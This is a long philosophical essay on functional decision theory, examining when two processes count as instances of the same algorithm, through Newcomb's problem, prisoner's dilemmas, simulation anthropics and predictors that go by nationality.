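A reader commented under the 2019 essay that the two calculators are "clearly isomorphic", just as they would be if they used different systems for writing numbers. Two things are isomorphic if a one-to-one translation turns one into the other and preserves how each works. The reader thought that if we talk about isomorphic algorithms, we don't need to decide whether they are "the same" algorithm.

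Suppose the predictor's simulation of the agent gives its answers in French. The agent can compare a world in which it outputs "one box" and the simulation outputs "une boîte" with a world in which it outputs "two boxes" and the simulation outputs "deux boîtes". The first world is better, so the agent takes one box. The reader's reason for using this translation and not some other was that it covers what matters to the problem at hand. The agent and the simulation also differ in weight, speed and power consumption, but none of this affects box B. If the predictor paid out according to electricity bills, the agent would have to take the difference in power consumption into account.

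The 2026 argument includes a similar case in more detail. An agent written in the programming language C sits in a red room. Its twin sits in a blue room and is written in "c", a language just like C except that capital and small letters have swapped meanings. The agent supposes that its function cooperates in the red room. A step-by-step record of that computation must then exist, ending in "cooperate". If the agent swaps "red" and "blue" throughout the record, the result is still a legal computation, so the function cooperates in the blue room too. The agent can also prove that translating a program from C into c never changes what it does, so the twin cooperates. The same steps show that if the agent's function defects, the twin defects too, so the agent cooperates.

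The agent needs to know the twin's program, but it never asks what the twin's symbols really mean. The colour swap works only if the program treats red and blue alike, because swapping the colours in a program with a special rule for red rooms would produce a different program.

The essay that proposed pragmatic FDT in July 2026 develops the isomorphism reply into a definition. Let f be the function that one process computes and g the function that the other computes. Let s translate inputs of f into inputs of g, and let t translate outputs of f into outputs of g, both one to one. Then f and g are isomorphic if, for every input x,

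g(s(x)) = t(f(x))

In other words, translating the input and then applying g gives the same result as applying f and then translating the output. For MacAskill's calculators, s leaves the input unchanged and t flips the sign of the output. Our calculator turns 6288 + 1048 into 7336, and t turns that into −7336, which is what the foreign calculator shows. The same holds for every other sum, so the calculators are isomorphic whatever the sign means.

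Inputs and outputs here are broad classes of physical events. Every way of entering "2 + 2 =" counts as the same input, even if it happens by accident, and every "4" on the screen counts as the same output, although the atoms are never arranged in quite the same way twice. The translation can also be partial. If somebody smashes one calculator, the translation doesn't have to match this to anything in the other. For a pair of identical prisoners, it is enough to know that both will cooperate or both will defect.

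The equation must hold for every input, because any two functions can satisfy it for a single input. If f turns x into y, and g turns some other input into some other output, we can always choose s to match the inputs and t to match the outputs. So we can't learn whether two calculators are isomorphic by watching each do one sum. The covariation test instead keeps the input fixed and supposes a different output, though both tests give the same result for the calculators.

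### Pragmatic FDT

The July 2026 essay counts two algorithms as equivalent if somebody can build the equivalence. An agent that follows pragmatic FDT decides in four steps:

1. It works out what CDT recommends and how much it can expect to get by doing that. This is the default.
2. It searches the world for processes that are probably isomorphic to its own decision process.
3. For each candidate, it looks for the rule from inputs to outputs that would pay best, on the assumption that adopting a rule also sets the translated rule in the other process. It weights the result by the probability that the isomorphism is real. If it isn't real, the world behaves as CDT expects.
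4. If the best candidate beats the default, the agent acts on it. Otherwise it follows CDT.

In Newcomb's problem, a follower of CDT expects box B to be empty, so the default of taking both boxes is worth $1,000. Let p be the probability that the predictor is running a faithful simulation. Taking one box brings $1,000,000 if she is and nothing if she isn't, so the agent takes one box if p is above 1 in 1,000.

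This calculation depends on which beliefs the agent uses to calculate the default. Suppose the agent is sure that the simulation is faithful and that it will take one box. It then believes box B is full, and CDT, which holds the contents fixed, values taking both boxes at $1,001,000. This is more than the $1,000,000 available through the isomorphism, so under the fourth step the agent returns to CDT and takes both boxes. But once it expects to take both, it believes box B is empty, the default drops to $1,000, and the fourth step recommends one box again. To stop this cycle, the agent should calculate the default as if it had expected to follow CDT all along, but the four steps don't include this requirement.

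The essay calls an isomorphism exploitable if the agent can gain by acting on it. Whether it can depends on the payoffs as well as on the two processes. In a stag hunt, two hunters catch a stag only if both go after it, but either can catch a less valuable hare alone. If an agent plays this with a copy of itself and CDT already recommends the stag, the agent gains nothing from the isomorphism. The copy still passes the covariation test and is an instance of the agent's algorithm. Exploitability can therefore help identify which instances are worth thinking about, but it can't define what an instance is.

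The agent must also be able to carry out the rule it finds. Parfit's hitchhiker would benefit from appearing completely trustworthy, but a human hitchhiker may not be able to do this at will. The best rule available may be to become genuinely willing to pay, perhaps by focusing on their gratitude to the driver.

The author recommends finding isomorphisms with the methods people already use to judge whether two things compute the same function. Exact copies need little checking. Two thermostats from rival firms may share no circuitry but still switch on the heating under the same conditions, and two negotiators from the same culture may respond alike only to an insultingly low offer. If nobody can see inside a process, people can test it on many different inputs, searching hard for one where its output differs from the agent's. If someone claims to predict choices, randomised trials can show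 whether she tracks the decision itself or only something correlated with it, such as a gene.

These methods improve on the bare covariation test because they let the agent find instances without starting from a list. But they will still miss some. For example, somebody could build a process that is isomorphic to the agent only if the agent fails to notice the isomorphism. The essay accepts that the agent will often find no isomorphism and will fall back on CDT.

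The author says that pragmatic FDT ignores logical counterfactuals entirely. This is true of the search, which relies on how processes actually behave. It is harder to accept for the third step, in which the agent compares several rules although it will adopt only one. The author admits in a footnote that supposing the agent adopts a rule it won't adopt leads to a contradiction if the reasoning goes far enough. To stop the agent from reasoning that far, the author proposes fixing in advance how it represents its own rule and what it accepts as a likely isomorphism. Once the agent finds an isomorphism, it proceeds as if one intervention set both its own rule and the translated rule.

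Yudkowsky and Soares thought this joint change would need a theory of logical counterfactuals. Pragmatic FDT stipulates it instead. This may be good enough for an engineer, since the agent has tested the correspondence and has good reason to expect it to hold. But the stipulation can fail, as in the author's example of a predictor who rewards the agent for choosing its second-best option instead of its best.

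### Only two outputs

Most of the famous problems offer two options, and in those problems the isomorphism reply counts more things as instances of the agent than its defenders may want. Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem has three devices in her office, all of which work perfectly. The first is a computer running a copy of the agent's decision function. The second runs the same program, but its output wires are crossed, so it prints "both" when the program chooses one box and "one box" when the program chooses both. The third is a lamp that the predictor switches on if she forecasts that the agent will take one box.

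| Agent's function outputs | Copy prints | Crossed copy prints | Lamp |
|---|---|---|---|
| "One box" | "One box" | "Both" | On |
| "Both" | "Both" | "One box" | Off |

Each device would behave differently if the function's output were different, so each passes the covariation test. Each device's behaviour is also a relabelling of the agent's output. One relabelling swaps "one box" and "both", and another replaces them with "on" and "off".

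This always happens with two outputs. A lamp can respond to them in four ways: always on, always off, on for "one box" only, or on for "both" only. If it varies at all, it takes a different value for each output, which is all that a relabelling requires. With three options, a signal with three values can respond in 27 ways, of which 3 are constant, 6 are relabellings, and 18 vary with the choice without being relabellings of it. Requiring a relabelling is therefore stricter than requiring variation when there are three options, but not when there are two.

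The crossed copy is MacAskill's foreign calculator with only two possible displays. Anyone who calls the foreign calculator isomorphic to ours without further qualification must say the same about a device that always prints the opposite of what the agent chooses.

Varying the inputs doesn't separate the three devices either. If box A held $2,000,000, a follower of FDT would take both boxes. The copy would then print "both", the crossed copy would print "one box" and the lamp would be off, as their translations require. Varying the inputs does rule out a lamp that is on only because somebody forgot to switch it off.

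A stricter definition excludes the working lamp too. *Composition, Cooperation, and Coordination of Computational Systems* (2016) counts two systems as isomorphic only if the one-to-one translation also covers their internal states and holds at every time step, so a lamp with two states can't be isomorphic to a program with thousands. But this definition would also count bubble sort and quicksort as different, so a defender of FDT who wants to treat them as one algorithm can't use it. The crossed copy also still qualifies, since swapping two outputs is a one-to-one translation.

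### When the difference matters

Suppose the predictor fills box B whenever the copy prints "one box". The agent gets $1,000,000 by taking one box and $1,000 by taking both, so it takes one. Now suppose the predictor uses the crossed copy by mistake and trusts the printout. If the agent takes one box, the printout is "both", box B is empty and the agent gets nothing. If it takes both, box B is full and it gets $1,001,000. An agent that knows about the wires should take both boxes. But if the predictor also knows about the wires and corrects for them, the agent should take one.

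MacAskill's conclusion about Newcomb's problem therefore seems wrong, at least for examples like his calculators. FDT's advice can depend on which way the wires run in the predictor's office, but that is a physical fact, and reinterpreting the printout doesn't change it. The agent's money depends on what is in the box, whatever anyone calls the computation that determined its contents.

The same comparison works for any problem with two players and two options. An agent facing a copy compares the two outcomes in which both players make the same choice, while an agent facing an opposite compares the two in which they make different choices. In Yudkowsky and Soares's prisoner's dilemma, an agent cooperates with its twin but defects against an opposite, because against an opposite it would get $0 by cooperating and $1,001,000 by defecting.

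Sometimes both comparisons favour the same option. In a problem from *Cheating Death in Damascus*, an agent in Damascus learns that Death is coming tomorrow. Death has already predicted which city the agent will be in and must go there. His predictions are always right, and the agent dies if it meets him. The agent values survival at $1,000 and can either stay or pay $1 to flee to Aleppo. It dies either way, so a follower of FDT stays and saves the dollar. Suppose instead that a clerical error always sends Death to the other city. The agent now survives either way, so it should still stay and save the dollar.

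Knowing that another process is an instance is therefore not enough for an agent to act on. The agent also needs to know which of its outputs goes with which behaviour of that process. The covariation test as worded discards this information, but Pragmatic FDT keeps it because its third step uses a particular translation. An agent unsure which of two translations is right can weigh them by their probabilities.

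The difference between a copy and a mere indicator such as the lamp usually matters less. In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Levinstein and Soares imagine that Death knows nothing about how the agent thinks and looks up where the agent will be in an appointment book. If the book is reliable, they say, its contents depend on the output of the agent's decision procedure, and the agent should choose as it would if Death were running a copy.

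But an agent can sometimes exploit a copy of itself in a way that it can't exploit a book or a lamp. The essay on pragmatic FDT considers an agent that can tell whether it is inside the predictor's simulation. The agent's best rule is to take one box if it is simulated and both if it is real, which leaves it with $1,001,000. The simulation and the real agent still run the same function, but they receive different inputs, and the real agent can no longer infer from its own output what the simulation did. The agent can't do this with an appointment book because the book contains no version of the agent.

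The difference may also matter beyond the agent's winnings. In his comments on *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, Demski said he was happy for FDT to require a fact about which computation a process is running, because he thought he needed one anyway. Without it, he did not see how to reason about which of several observers one might be, or how to hold that a creature's suffering depends on the computations going on in it. The covariation test gives the same result for the copy and the lamp, but on that view, whether the predictor may switch off the copy could be a serious moral question, while switching off the lamp is obviously fine.

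## The money in the box and other effects of the choice

Many things in Newcomb's problem besides the lamp in the predictor's office would be different if the agent's output were. The lamp tracks a forecast, but some of the others look nothing like an agent. If the agent's function outputs "one box", the predictor's model of the agent gives the same answer, so she puts $1,000,000 in box B. The agent's hand takes only that box, and the next morning a local newspaper reports that the town has a new millionaire. If the function had output "both", the model would have too, the money would have stayed in the bank, the hand would have taken two boxes, and the newspaper would not have run that report.

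So the hand, the model, the money and the newspaper all pass the covariation test. The model is a reasonable candidate for an instance of the agent's algorithm, but the money is a counterexample to the claim that covariation is sufficient:

1. If the algorithm's output were "both", box B would be empty instead of full.
2. By the covariation test, the money in the box is therefore an instance of the algorithm.
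3. An instance runs the algorithm, which means taking in beliefs, goals and observations and arriving at a choice.
4. A stack of banknotes does nothing of the kind.
5. So something can pass the test without being an instance.

The contents of the box would change with the agent's output even in the 1% of cases where the predictor is wrong, so these errors don't undermine the first step. In Yudkowsky and Soares's model of the problem, a predictor who errs forecasts the opposite of what the agent does, so the contents would still change, only in the wrong direction. Carrying banknotes to the box is a process, even if a stack of banknotes isn't, and so is printing a newspaper. By this test, printing 20,000 copies of the newspaper would add 20,000 instances of the agent's algorithm.

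This is a problem for anyone who uses dependence to define what an instance is. It doesn't affect Yudkowsky and Soares, who say that their scribe's writing depends on the calculator but never that she runs its program.

### Direct and indirect dependence

An obvious fix is to count as instances only the things the output affects directly. If one arrow runs from the function to the forecast and another from the forecast to the box, then the forecast is an instance and the money is only an effect of it.

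But this depends on which nodes the graph includes. Yudkowsky and Soares note that their network for Newcomb's problem has more nodes than it needs, and that one could merge the prediction and box B into a single node. The function's arrow would then run straight to the money. Conversely, if we add a node for the model's printout between the function and the predictor's forecast, the function affects the forecast only indirectly, and the forecast stops being an instance. An FDT agent would make the same choice with any of these graphs, because they all give the same probabilities for what is in the box, so the theory gives no reason to prefer one of them.

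A better version of the test ignores the drawing and asks whether another physical thing lies between the output and the thing being tested. The money no longer varies with the output if we hold the forecast fixed, while the forecast still varies if we hold the money fixed. This correctly places the forecast before the money, but the same reasoning applies inside a single computation. If we hold fixed the complete state of the predictor's computer at noon, its state a second later no longer varies with the output. Every later stage of the simulation would then be only an effect of an earlier one, and only the first physical event to depend on the output would count as an instance. To avoid this, we would have to decide which stages make up one process before applying the test.

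### More inputs and more steps

Perhaps an instance has to match the algorithm on every input, and not only on the problem at hand. Let f(x) be the agent's output on input x, which includes the amount in box A, and let m(x) be what the predictor leaves in box B when the agent faces x. If she never errs, then for every x

m(x) = $1,000,000 if f(x) = "one box", and $0 if f(x) = "both".

The two possible amounts of money correspond one-to-one with the two outputs, so the money meets the definition of an isomorphism in the essay on pragmatic FDT without relabelling the inputs. Any other effect that reliably indicates the output also meets the definition, no matter how many inputs we try.

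We could go further and require each process to respond to the input by itself. If the scribe can't add and we take away her calculator, she can't respond to 6288 + 1048. A stack of banknotes can't respond to Newcomb's problem either. This repair excludes both, and people can check it by experiment, by giving a machine a different input and observing what it does. But it replaces the covariation test, which keeps the input fixed. It also requires us to decide what counts as part of the process. The banknotes alone can't take an input, but the predictor's office can, since it takes a description of a problem and produces a full or empty box.

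Another repair requires the process to go through the algorithm's intermediate steps, such as calculating and comparing the options' expected values. This excludes the money but, unfortunately, also excludes some predictors. Yudkowsky and Soares allow the predictor's representation of the agent to be a simulation, a mental model or notes on scratch paper, and they say the predictor is not literally implementing the agent's function. If she proves in half a page that the agent will take one box, she skips most of the agent's steps, but her forecast still depends on the agent's output.

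Applying this repair also requires a theory of implementation, which says which states of a brain or a chip count as which steps. Hanson complained about the lack of one in 2009. Anyone who had such a theory could use it to find the instances directly, without the covariation test.

*Dissolving confusion around functional decision theory* defines dependence more narrowly. According to a newsletter summary, the post counts a predictor as dependent on an agent to the extent that the predictions rest on correlations that choosing the agent's source code can't confound. This excludes the money, which makes no predictions. But it also seems to exclude the twin in the prisoner's dilemma, because she makes a choice and need not predict anything.

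A defender of the test might make the weaker claim that anything that covaries with the output has an instance somewhere in its causal history. This is true of the money and the newspaper, which both depend on the predictor's model or on the agent. But the test would still give some false positives, because a device can sometimes get part of an answer by a shortcut, such as finding the last digit of a sum by adding only the last digits.

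### Whether FDT needs the distinction

It may be better not to repair the test. An FDT agent compares her options by imagining changes in whatever depends on her output, which includes the money whether or not it is an instance. Her expected winnings don't change if she reclassifies the money as a copy of herself or the predictor's model as a mere effect. Yudkowsky and Soares don't seem to think the classification matters much either. They say in a footnote that they talk about a function that decision-makers implement "only to simplify exposition", and that one could instead say that the decision-makers depend on each other.

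Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, set up decision problems in much this way. Their problems contain "dependants", which are parts of the environment, possibly other agents, whose behaviour depends on the agent's policy. A dependence function F gives the dependant's policy for each policy the agent might have. If F returns the agent's policy unchanged, the dependant is effectively a copy of the agent. They judge policies by EDT's standard rather than FDT's, so the best policy is the one with the highest expected payoff, calculated before the problem begins and conditional on the agent having that policy.

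Other dependants have other functions. In one of their examples, Newcomb's predictor is right only 75% of the time. If the agent takes one box with probability p, box B is full with probability

F(p) = 0.25 + 0.5p.

Taking one box is then worth $750,000, and taking both is worth $251,000. The agent can work this out without asking whether the predictor runs a copy of it, consults a psychologist or uses some other method.

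As far as choosing goes, this deflationary answer seems right. An FDT agent could do without the word "instance".

### Counting copies

The distinction matters again if the agent cares about the copies themselves. If someone offers an hour of pleasure to every instance of the agent's algorithm, the agent can't value the offer using a list of instances that includes 20,000 newspapers. A participant in the online discussion *Would solving logical counterfactuals solve anthropics* imagines a coin toss that decides whether an identical copy of them will exist tomorrow. Even if they can coordinate perfectly with the copy, they still have to decide how much to value its well-being. Another participant replied that this is a question about values, not decision theory. That may be right, but an agent with such values still has to know what counts as a copy before it can compare its options.

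Copies also matter to an agent that is unsure which observer it is. Cooper and colleagues study agents that follow CDT but think they might be inside the predictor's simulation. If such an agent is real, leaving box A behind costs it $1,000. If it is simulated, taking one box causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in box B. An agent that gives each possibility a probability of one half gains $499,500 on average by taking one box, so it does so on purely causal grounds.

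To do this calculation, the agent needs some idea of how many simulations there are. Cooper and colleagues suppose that the predictor who is right 75% of the time tosses a coin. On heads, she fills the box with probability 1/2. On tails, she simulates the agent and fills the box if and only if the simulation takes one box. The probability that the agent is the simulation is disputed, as in the Sleeping Beauty problem, where a coin toss decides whether a person wakes once or twice, with no memory of any earlier waking. "Halfers" keep the probability of tails at 1/2 and divide it equally between the two copies that exist on tails, so the agent has a 1/4 chance of being the simulation. "Thirders" give equal weight to the real agent on heads, the real agent on tails and the simulation, so the chance is 1/3.

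Both take one box when box A holds $1,000, but they can disagree when it holds more. Let q be the probability of being a simulation that the predictor uses, r the probability of being real, and *a* the amount in box A. Taking one box is better if q × $1,000,000 is more than r × *a*. Now suppose that on tails the predictor also runs a second simulation and ignores its answer. The results are:

| | Probability of being simulated | One box is better if box A holds less than |
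|---|---|---|
| **Thirder, one simulation** | 1/3 | $500,000 |
| **Thirder, plus an ignored one** | 1/2 | $500,000 |
| **Halfer, one simulation** | 1/4 | $333,333 |
| **Halfer, plus an ignored one** | 1/3 | $250,000 |

The ignored simulation makes the thirder more confident of being simulated but doesn't affect its choice. Cooper and colleagues prove a general version of this. If some number of simulations can produce a dependence, a larger number can too, with the predictor ignoring the extra ones. The extra simulations change a thirder's beliefs about where it is, but not which policies CDT allows it. An agent can also get the thirder's threshold of $500,000 from F without thinking about simulations.

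The halfer, however, has to count simulations that have no effect on the money. With $300,000 in box A, it takes one box if there is one simulation, but both boxes if there is also a second simulation whose output is ignored.

Cooper and colleagues also suggest that perhaps the agent should think it might be the prediction, even if the predictor doesn't literally simulate the agent. They say this might be justified because an agent should treat anything that will act exactly as it does as an exact copy of itself. But the money varies with the agent's choice just as reliably as the prediction does, and the agent shouldn't wonder whether it is the money. An account of what an agent might be therefore needs a narrower criterion than covariation with its choice.

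Participants in the online discussion disagree about whether such an account is needed. One calls "which version am I?" a meaningless question, because the agent is the algorithm and it makes no difference how many machines run it. Another suggests treating such questions as bets. The agent would count everyone whose decision to accept the bet is linked to its own, separating those who observe some fact A from those who observe that A is false. This proposal needs a way to tell linked *agents* from other linked things, and the covariation test doesn't provide one.

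### An answer that nobody uses

An ignored simulation, like the machine with the blank screen, is a possible counterexample to the claim that covariation is necessary. Suppose a generous predictor perfectly simulates the agent, looks at the result, and puts $1,000,000 in box B regardless. She seems to run the agent's algorithm, even though the money in the box doesn't depend on its output.

The test's result depends on what we count as the process. The computer in her office passes, but the office as a whole fails if we judge it by what it delivers. If we judge the office by everything that happens inside it, it passes, but then so do the town and the planet, since they contain the office.

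The agent's choice is much easier. Box B is full whatever the agent does, so the agent gets $1,000,000 by taking only Box B and $1,001,000 by taking both boxes. It should take both, even though a perfect copy of it is running in the next room.

### An idle backup

A process whose output does get used is a harder case for the test. Suppose the other player in the prisoner's dilemma is a robot with two chips. The main chip runs the agent's algorithm and controls the robot's arm. A backup chip monitors the main chip's output. If the output is anything other than "cooperate", the backup takes control of the arm and presses "cooperate". If the output is "cooperate", the backup switches itself off.

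An agent that doesn't know about the backup expects the robot to make the same choice it does, so it cooperates. The robot's main chip reaches the same answer, the backup switches off, and the arm presses the button. The robot would have pressed the same button had the output been "defect", so it fails the test, even though by any ordinary standard it has just run the agent's algorithm and acted on the result. If we judge the robot by what its arm does, it is an exception to the claim in *Cheating Death in Damascus* that all implementations of a function covary. A spare chip running the same algorithm would not cause this problem, because its answer would have changed too.

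An agent that knows about the backup should defect and collect $1,001,000. If the robot's main chip has the same information, it also outputs "defect", and the backup takes over. So the backup goes unused only when the agent is mistaken about the robot or has some other reason to cooperate.

Philosophers have met this problem in trying to define causes. On David Lewis's account, one event depends causally on another when the first would occur if the second did, and would not occur if the second didn't. In the post *Question about Lewis counterfactual theory of causation*, a reader asks how one event could cause another that doesn't depend on it. Lewis's definition of causation allows this because it requires only a chain of dependence, and the robot provides an example. The signal in the wire depends on the main chip's answer. The arm's movement depends on the signal, because the backup has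 switched off by the time the signal is traveling. The answer therefore causes the movement, even though the backup would have moved the arm without that answer.

The covariation test could borrow this idea and count a process as an instance if a chain of dependence leads to it from the algorithm's output. The robot would then pass. But chains also lead to effects that the original test leaves out. Suppose Newcomb's predictor fills box B because her model of the agent takes one box, and a sponsor would fill it if she didn't. The money doesn't vary with the agent's output, so it fails the original test, but a chain leads to it through the predictor's forecast. An agent that relied on chains would think its choice determined what was in box B, so it would take one box and miss out on $1,000.

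## A predictor that goes by nationality

Newcomb's predictor doesn't need to know anything about how the agent reasons. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill supposes that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both, and that the predictor knows only the agent's nationality. A predictor could also use the agent's past behaviour, or paint the transparent box the agent's favourite colour and expect the agent to find it hard to leave behind. None of these predictors runs the agent's algorithm or anything like it.

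Such a predictor will often be wrong, but EDT still recommends taking one box if she is right more than 50.05% of the time. Suppose she is right with probability *a*, whichever choice the agent makes. EDT goes by the correlation, so it recommends one box when *a* × $1,000,000 is more than (1 − *a*) × $1,000,000 + $1,000.

MacAskill thinks that most ways of predicting a choice are this crude, and that an FDT agent would treat their success as mere correlation and take both boxes. He finds this awkward for FDT because the appeal of taking one box never seemed to depend on the predictor's method. The covariation test is only about whether this predictor's forecast would be different if this agent's output were.

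### Nationality as a fixed fact

Suppose the predictor always fills box B for Scots and never for the English. Several readers of the 2019 essay thought it obvious that its forecast would stay the same if the agent's algorithm had a different output. A Scot who takes both boxes still leaves with $1,001,000, and an English agent who takes only box B leaves with nothing. On this view, the predictor doesn't count as an instance of the agent's algorithm, and FDT is right to recommend taking both boxes.

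*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* reaches the same verdict, because an agent's rule for choosing doesn't determine its nationality. A footnote discusses English agents who fake a Scottish accent. This works only if the predictor can't tell a fake accent from a real one, and in that case she is going by accent, which an agent can choose.

One reader noticed that EDT might also recommend both boxes. No English agent ever finds the million, so for an agent who knows she is English, taking one box is no evidence that the money is there. The example is therefore a Newcomb problem only for an agent who doesn't know her nationality. Suppose she was adopted as a baby and thinks she is equally likely to be Scottish or English, and that 80% of Scots and 20% of the English take one box. Taking one box raises her probability of being Scottish to 0.8, so its expected value under EDT is $800,000,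 against $201,000 for taking both. If she holds her birthplace fixed, the expected values are $500,000 and $501,000, and she takes both. This problem has the same structure as the smoking lesion, with birthplace in place of the lesion, and FDT's defenders willingly ignore the correlation in the smoking lesion.

### A shared fairy tale

Demski gave a different answer in his comments on a draft of the essay. He was sympathetic to the worry that FDT takes both boxes too often, but he thought the forecast might depend on the agent's output. Suppose the agent is a Scot whose choice to take both boxes has something to do with a fairy tale that 10% of Scots read as children. If the agent took one box, the other readers of the tale might do so too. The predictor's statistics about Scots would then change, though Demski granted that a change of 10% might not alter her forecast.

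This answer needs the fairy tale to work differently from the lesion. If the tale merely gave its readers a taste for owning more boxes, it would be a common cause of their choices. An intervention on the agent's output would cut the arrow from the tale to the agent and leave the other readers' choices unchanged. But if the tale taught them all the same argument about predictors, they carry out the same reasoning when they face the boxes, so supposing that this reasoning ends differently changes what all of them do. Demski had something like this in mind when he suggested a "logico-causal" reason for the regularity.

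Even a weak link of this kind can matter. Let F₁ be the probability that box B is full if the agent's function outputs "one box", and F₀ the probability if it outputs "both". Taking one box is better if

F₁ × $1,000,000 > F₀ × $1,000,000 + $1,000,

or in other words if F₁ − F₀ is more than 0.001. If the predictor fills the box with a probability equal to the share of Scots who take one box, the agent's reasoning has to move only one Scot in a thousand. That is about 5,500 people, and the readers of the fairy tale are a hundred times as many.

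If the predictor instead follows the majority, filling the box whenever more than half of Scots take one box, the same 10-point shift may achieve nothing:

| How the predictor decides | Share of Scots taking one box if the readers take both | Share if the readers take one | Value of taking both | Value of taking one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Probability equal to the share** | 60% | 70% | $601,000 | $700,000 |
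| **Majority** | 60% | 70% | $1,001,000 | $1,000,000 |
| **Majority** | 45% | 55% | $1,000 | $1,000,000 |

An agent will rarely know the share so exactly. If the readers take both boxes, the share must be between 0% and 90%, and their switching to one box would change the majority only if the share is between 40% and 50%. An agent who considers every value equally likely gives this a probability of one in nine, so taking one box is worth about $110,000 more than taking both. The agent should take both only if it is at least 99.9% sure that the readers' switch wouldn't change the majority.

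These calculations assume that the predictor's statistics reflect what the readers do. If she collected them from earlier players, the agent must suppose that they chose differently too. FDT allows this because a function isn't tied to a particular time. The assumption also matters to the claim in *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* that Scots who see through the predictor take both boxes and get the best outcome of all. This is true of a single Scot, who gains $1,000. But if all Scots reason this way and the predictor keeps her statistics up to date, she stops filling their boxes, and each of them gets $1,000 instead of $1,000,000. One of the 2019 readers made an exception for roughly this reason, suggesting that FDT might recommend taking one box if Scotland were known for following FDT.

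### How much to change

Whether the readers move with the agent depends on exactly what the agent supposes. *Contaminated Worlds Theory*, an essay on FDT's impossible suppositions, lists several ways to suppose that 6288 + 1048 isn't 7336. Addition might go wrong only for that pair of numbers. Addition might be another operation, such as subtraction. Or the numeral "1048" might stand for some other number. The essay raises the same question about FDT. If FDT recommended both boxes, would it differ only on this input, or would it use a different procedure throughout?

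For the Scottish agent, the narrowest supposition changes the function's output only for this agent's exact beliefs and observations. No other Scot shares all of these, so nobody else's choice changes, F₁ − F₀ is 0, and the agent takes both boxes. A broader supposition changes the conclusion of the argument in the fairy tale, so F₁ − F₀ is 0.1 if the predictor matches the share of Scots, and the agent takes one box. An even broader supposition changes what any careful reasoner concludes about Newcomb's problem, so many of the English change their choices too. The covariation test gives no reason to prefer any of these suppositions.

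The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, who had refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a journal, raised a closely related difficulty in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018). Suppose FDT gives one output for a problem P and another for a different problem P′. If an agent supposes a different output for P, can it hold the output for P′ fixed? If it can't, Schwarz pointed out, FDT will sometimes recommend an act because of the advantages of a different act in a different problem. But if it always can, Scots who faced slightly different amounts of money, or who have different memories, don't show what the agent's choice affects.

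Schwarz also wondered why an agent couldn't instead suppose something possible, namely that it is the kind of agent who takes one box. The agent would still have to decide whether other Scots would be of that kind too.

In his case of a father and child, the child is deciding whether to have children, which would make the child's life miserable. The child has reason to believe that the father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended not having children, the child would probably never have existed. Suppose a happy life is worth 100 to the child, a miserable one 40 and never existing 0, and let q be the probability that the father's choice varies with the child's. If the child's function outputs "have children", the child gets 40. If it outputs "don't", the child gets 100 × (1 − q) on average, provided that the child doesn't hold its own existence fixed. So FDT recommends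 having children, and therefore a miserable life, whenever q is above 0.6.

A commenter objected in 2022 that the two choices can't be the same. The child's existence depends on the function's output, but the father's need not have, so something must have been different for him. The commenter thought that any such difference would remove the link between their choices. Schwarz replied that the child only needs some reason to believe that the choices were the same, and asked for a proper application of FDT instead of "hand-wavy remarks about entanglement". He seems right to ask, because a difference in circumstances doesn't always break the link. The twins in the red and blue rooms had different inputs, but their program treated the two colours alike. Whether the father's circumstances would matter depends on the details of the function, which nobody has written down.

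### Brothers, near copies and successive AI models

The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) pressed this difficulty much further in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, asking whether a change in one person's algorithm would change the algorithm of a brother or an almost exact copy, and whether a change in Claude Opus 4.6, an AI model made by Anthropic, would change its successor, Claude Opus 4.7. These are different functions, and Bentham's Bulldog denies that there is any fact about what one would output if, impossibly, the other's output were different. If that is right, FDT gives no advice even in Newcomb's problem, since a realistic predictor won't run an exact simulation.

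An obvious repair is to use ordinary probabilities. The agent asks how much money it would expect if it learned that its algorithm outputs "one box", and how much if it learned that it outputs "both". But this brings back EDT's problem with the smoking lesion. Bentham's Bulldog then considers restricting the method to other algorithms, so that the lesion no longer counts, but offers a counterexample in which an algorithm checks for the lesion and, on finding it, both damages the person's health and makes them more likely to smoke. The agent's choice is then evidence about what another algorithm does, so the agent again gives up smoking for no benefit.

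The essay concludes that FDT needs a measure of similarity between algorithms that ignores irrelevant features, such as whether two people make similar jokes, and that isn't just the correlation between their decisions. It expresses doubt that any such measure exists.

One participant replied that we can prove, without collecting statistics on their outputs, that bubble sort and quicksort always give the same result. We can also prove that a version of quicksort altered to swap two numbers at the end 1% of the time still agrees with bubble sort in the other 99% of runs. This shows that similarity can be more than a correlation, at least for programs whose workings we understand. Another participant answered that there is no general procedure for deciding whether two programs compute the same function. A more serious problem is that FDT needs an account of how one program's output depends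 on another's when the two sometimes disagree and neither uses the other as a subroutine.

Brothers are in that position, and so are successive AI models. Suppose two models give the same answer to 95% of a large set of dilemmas. They might have learned the same way of reasoning, or different ways that usually lead to the same answer. In the second case, if one model's reasoning had ended differently, we would have no reason to expect the other's to change, even if the two agreed on every dilemma. We can't infer how much they covary from their rate of agreement alone.

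Bentham's Bulldog also describes a case in which two predictors always agree. One checks for a gene that goes with taking both boxes 99.9% of the time. The other simulates the agent with 99.9% accuracy and errs in exactly the cases where the gene is misleading. According to the essay, FDT takes both boxes when the first predictor fills the box and one box when the second does. This seems absurd, since their forecasts are the same. If both sent their forecasts and the money depended on the first to arrive, surely nobody should care which predictor sent it.

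Several replies denied that FDT treats the gene and the simulation differently. If the simulation errs exactly when the gene does, then it would still take both boxes when a carrier of the gene took only one. The simulation's forecast matches the gene's whatever the agent does, so it fails the covariation test, and FDT takes both boxes in each case.

This reply works if the two predictors would still agree were the algorithm's output different. If they merely happen to agree about everyone who has actually played, a different output could change the simulation's forecast but not the gene-based one. FDT would then treat the predictors differently, and the order in which the forecasts arrived would affect its recommendation. Whether this is absurd depends on whether one thinks what a predictor *would* have forecast can matter when one already knows that the actual forecasts match. Anyone who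 accepts the example of the two pink calculators already thinks two things can match without depending on anything in common.

### A sudden change of advice

MacAskill also complains that FDT draws a sharp line where none exists. If a physical process, like the lesion, tends both to make people take one box and to put money in box B, FDT ignores the correlation and takes both boxes. But the process could instead work through another person, who looks at it, sees that it will make the agent take one box, and puts the money in. MacAskill expects FDT's defenders to switch to one box in that case, since somebody is now making a prediction, and he finds it arbitrary that this should matter.

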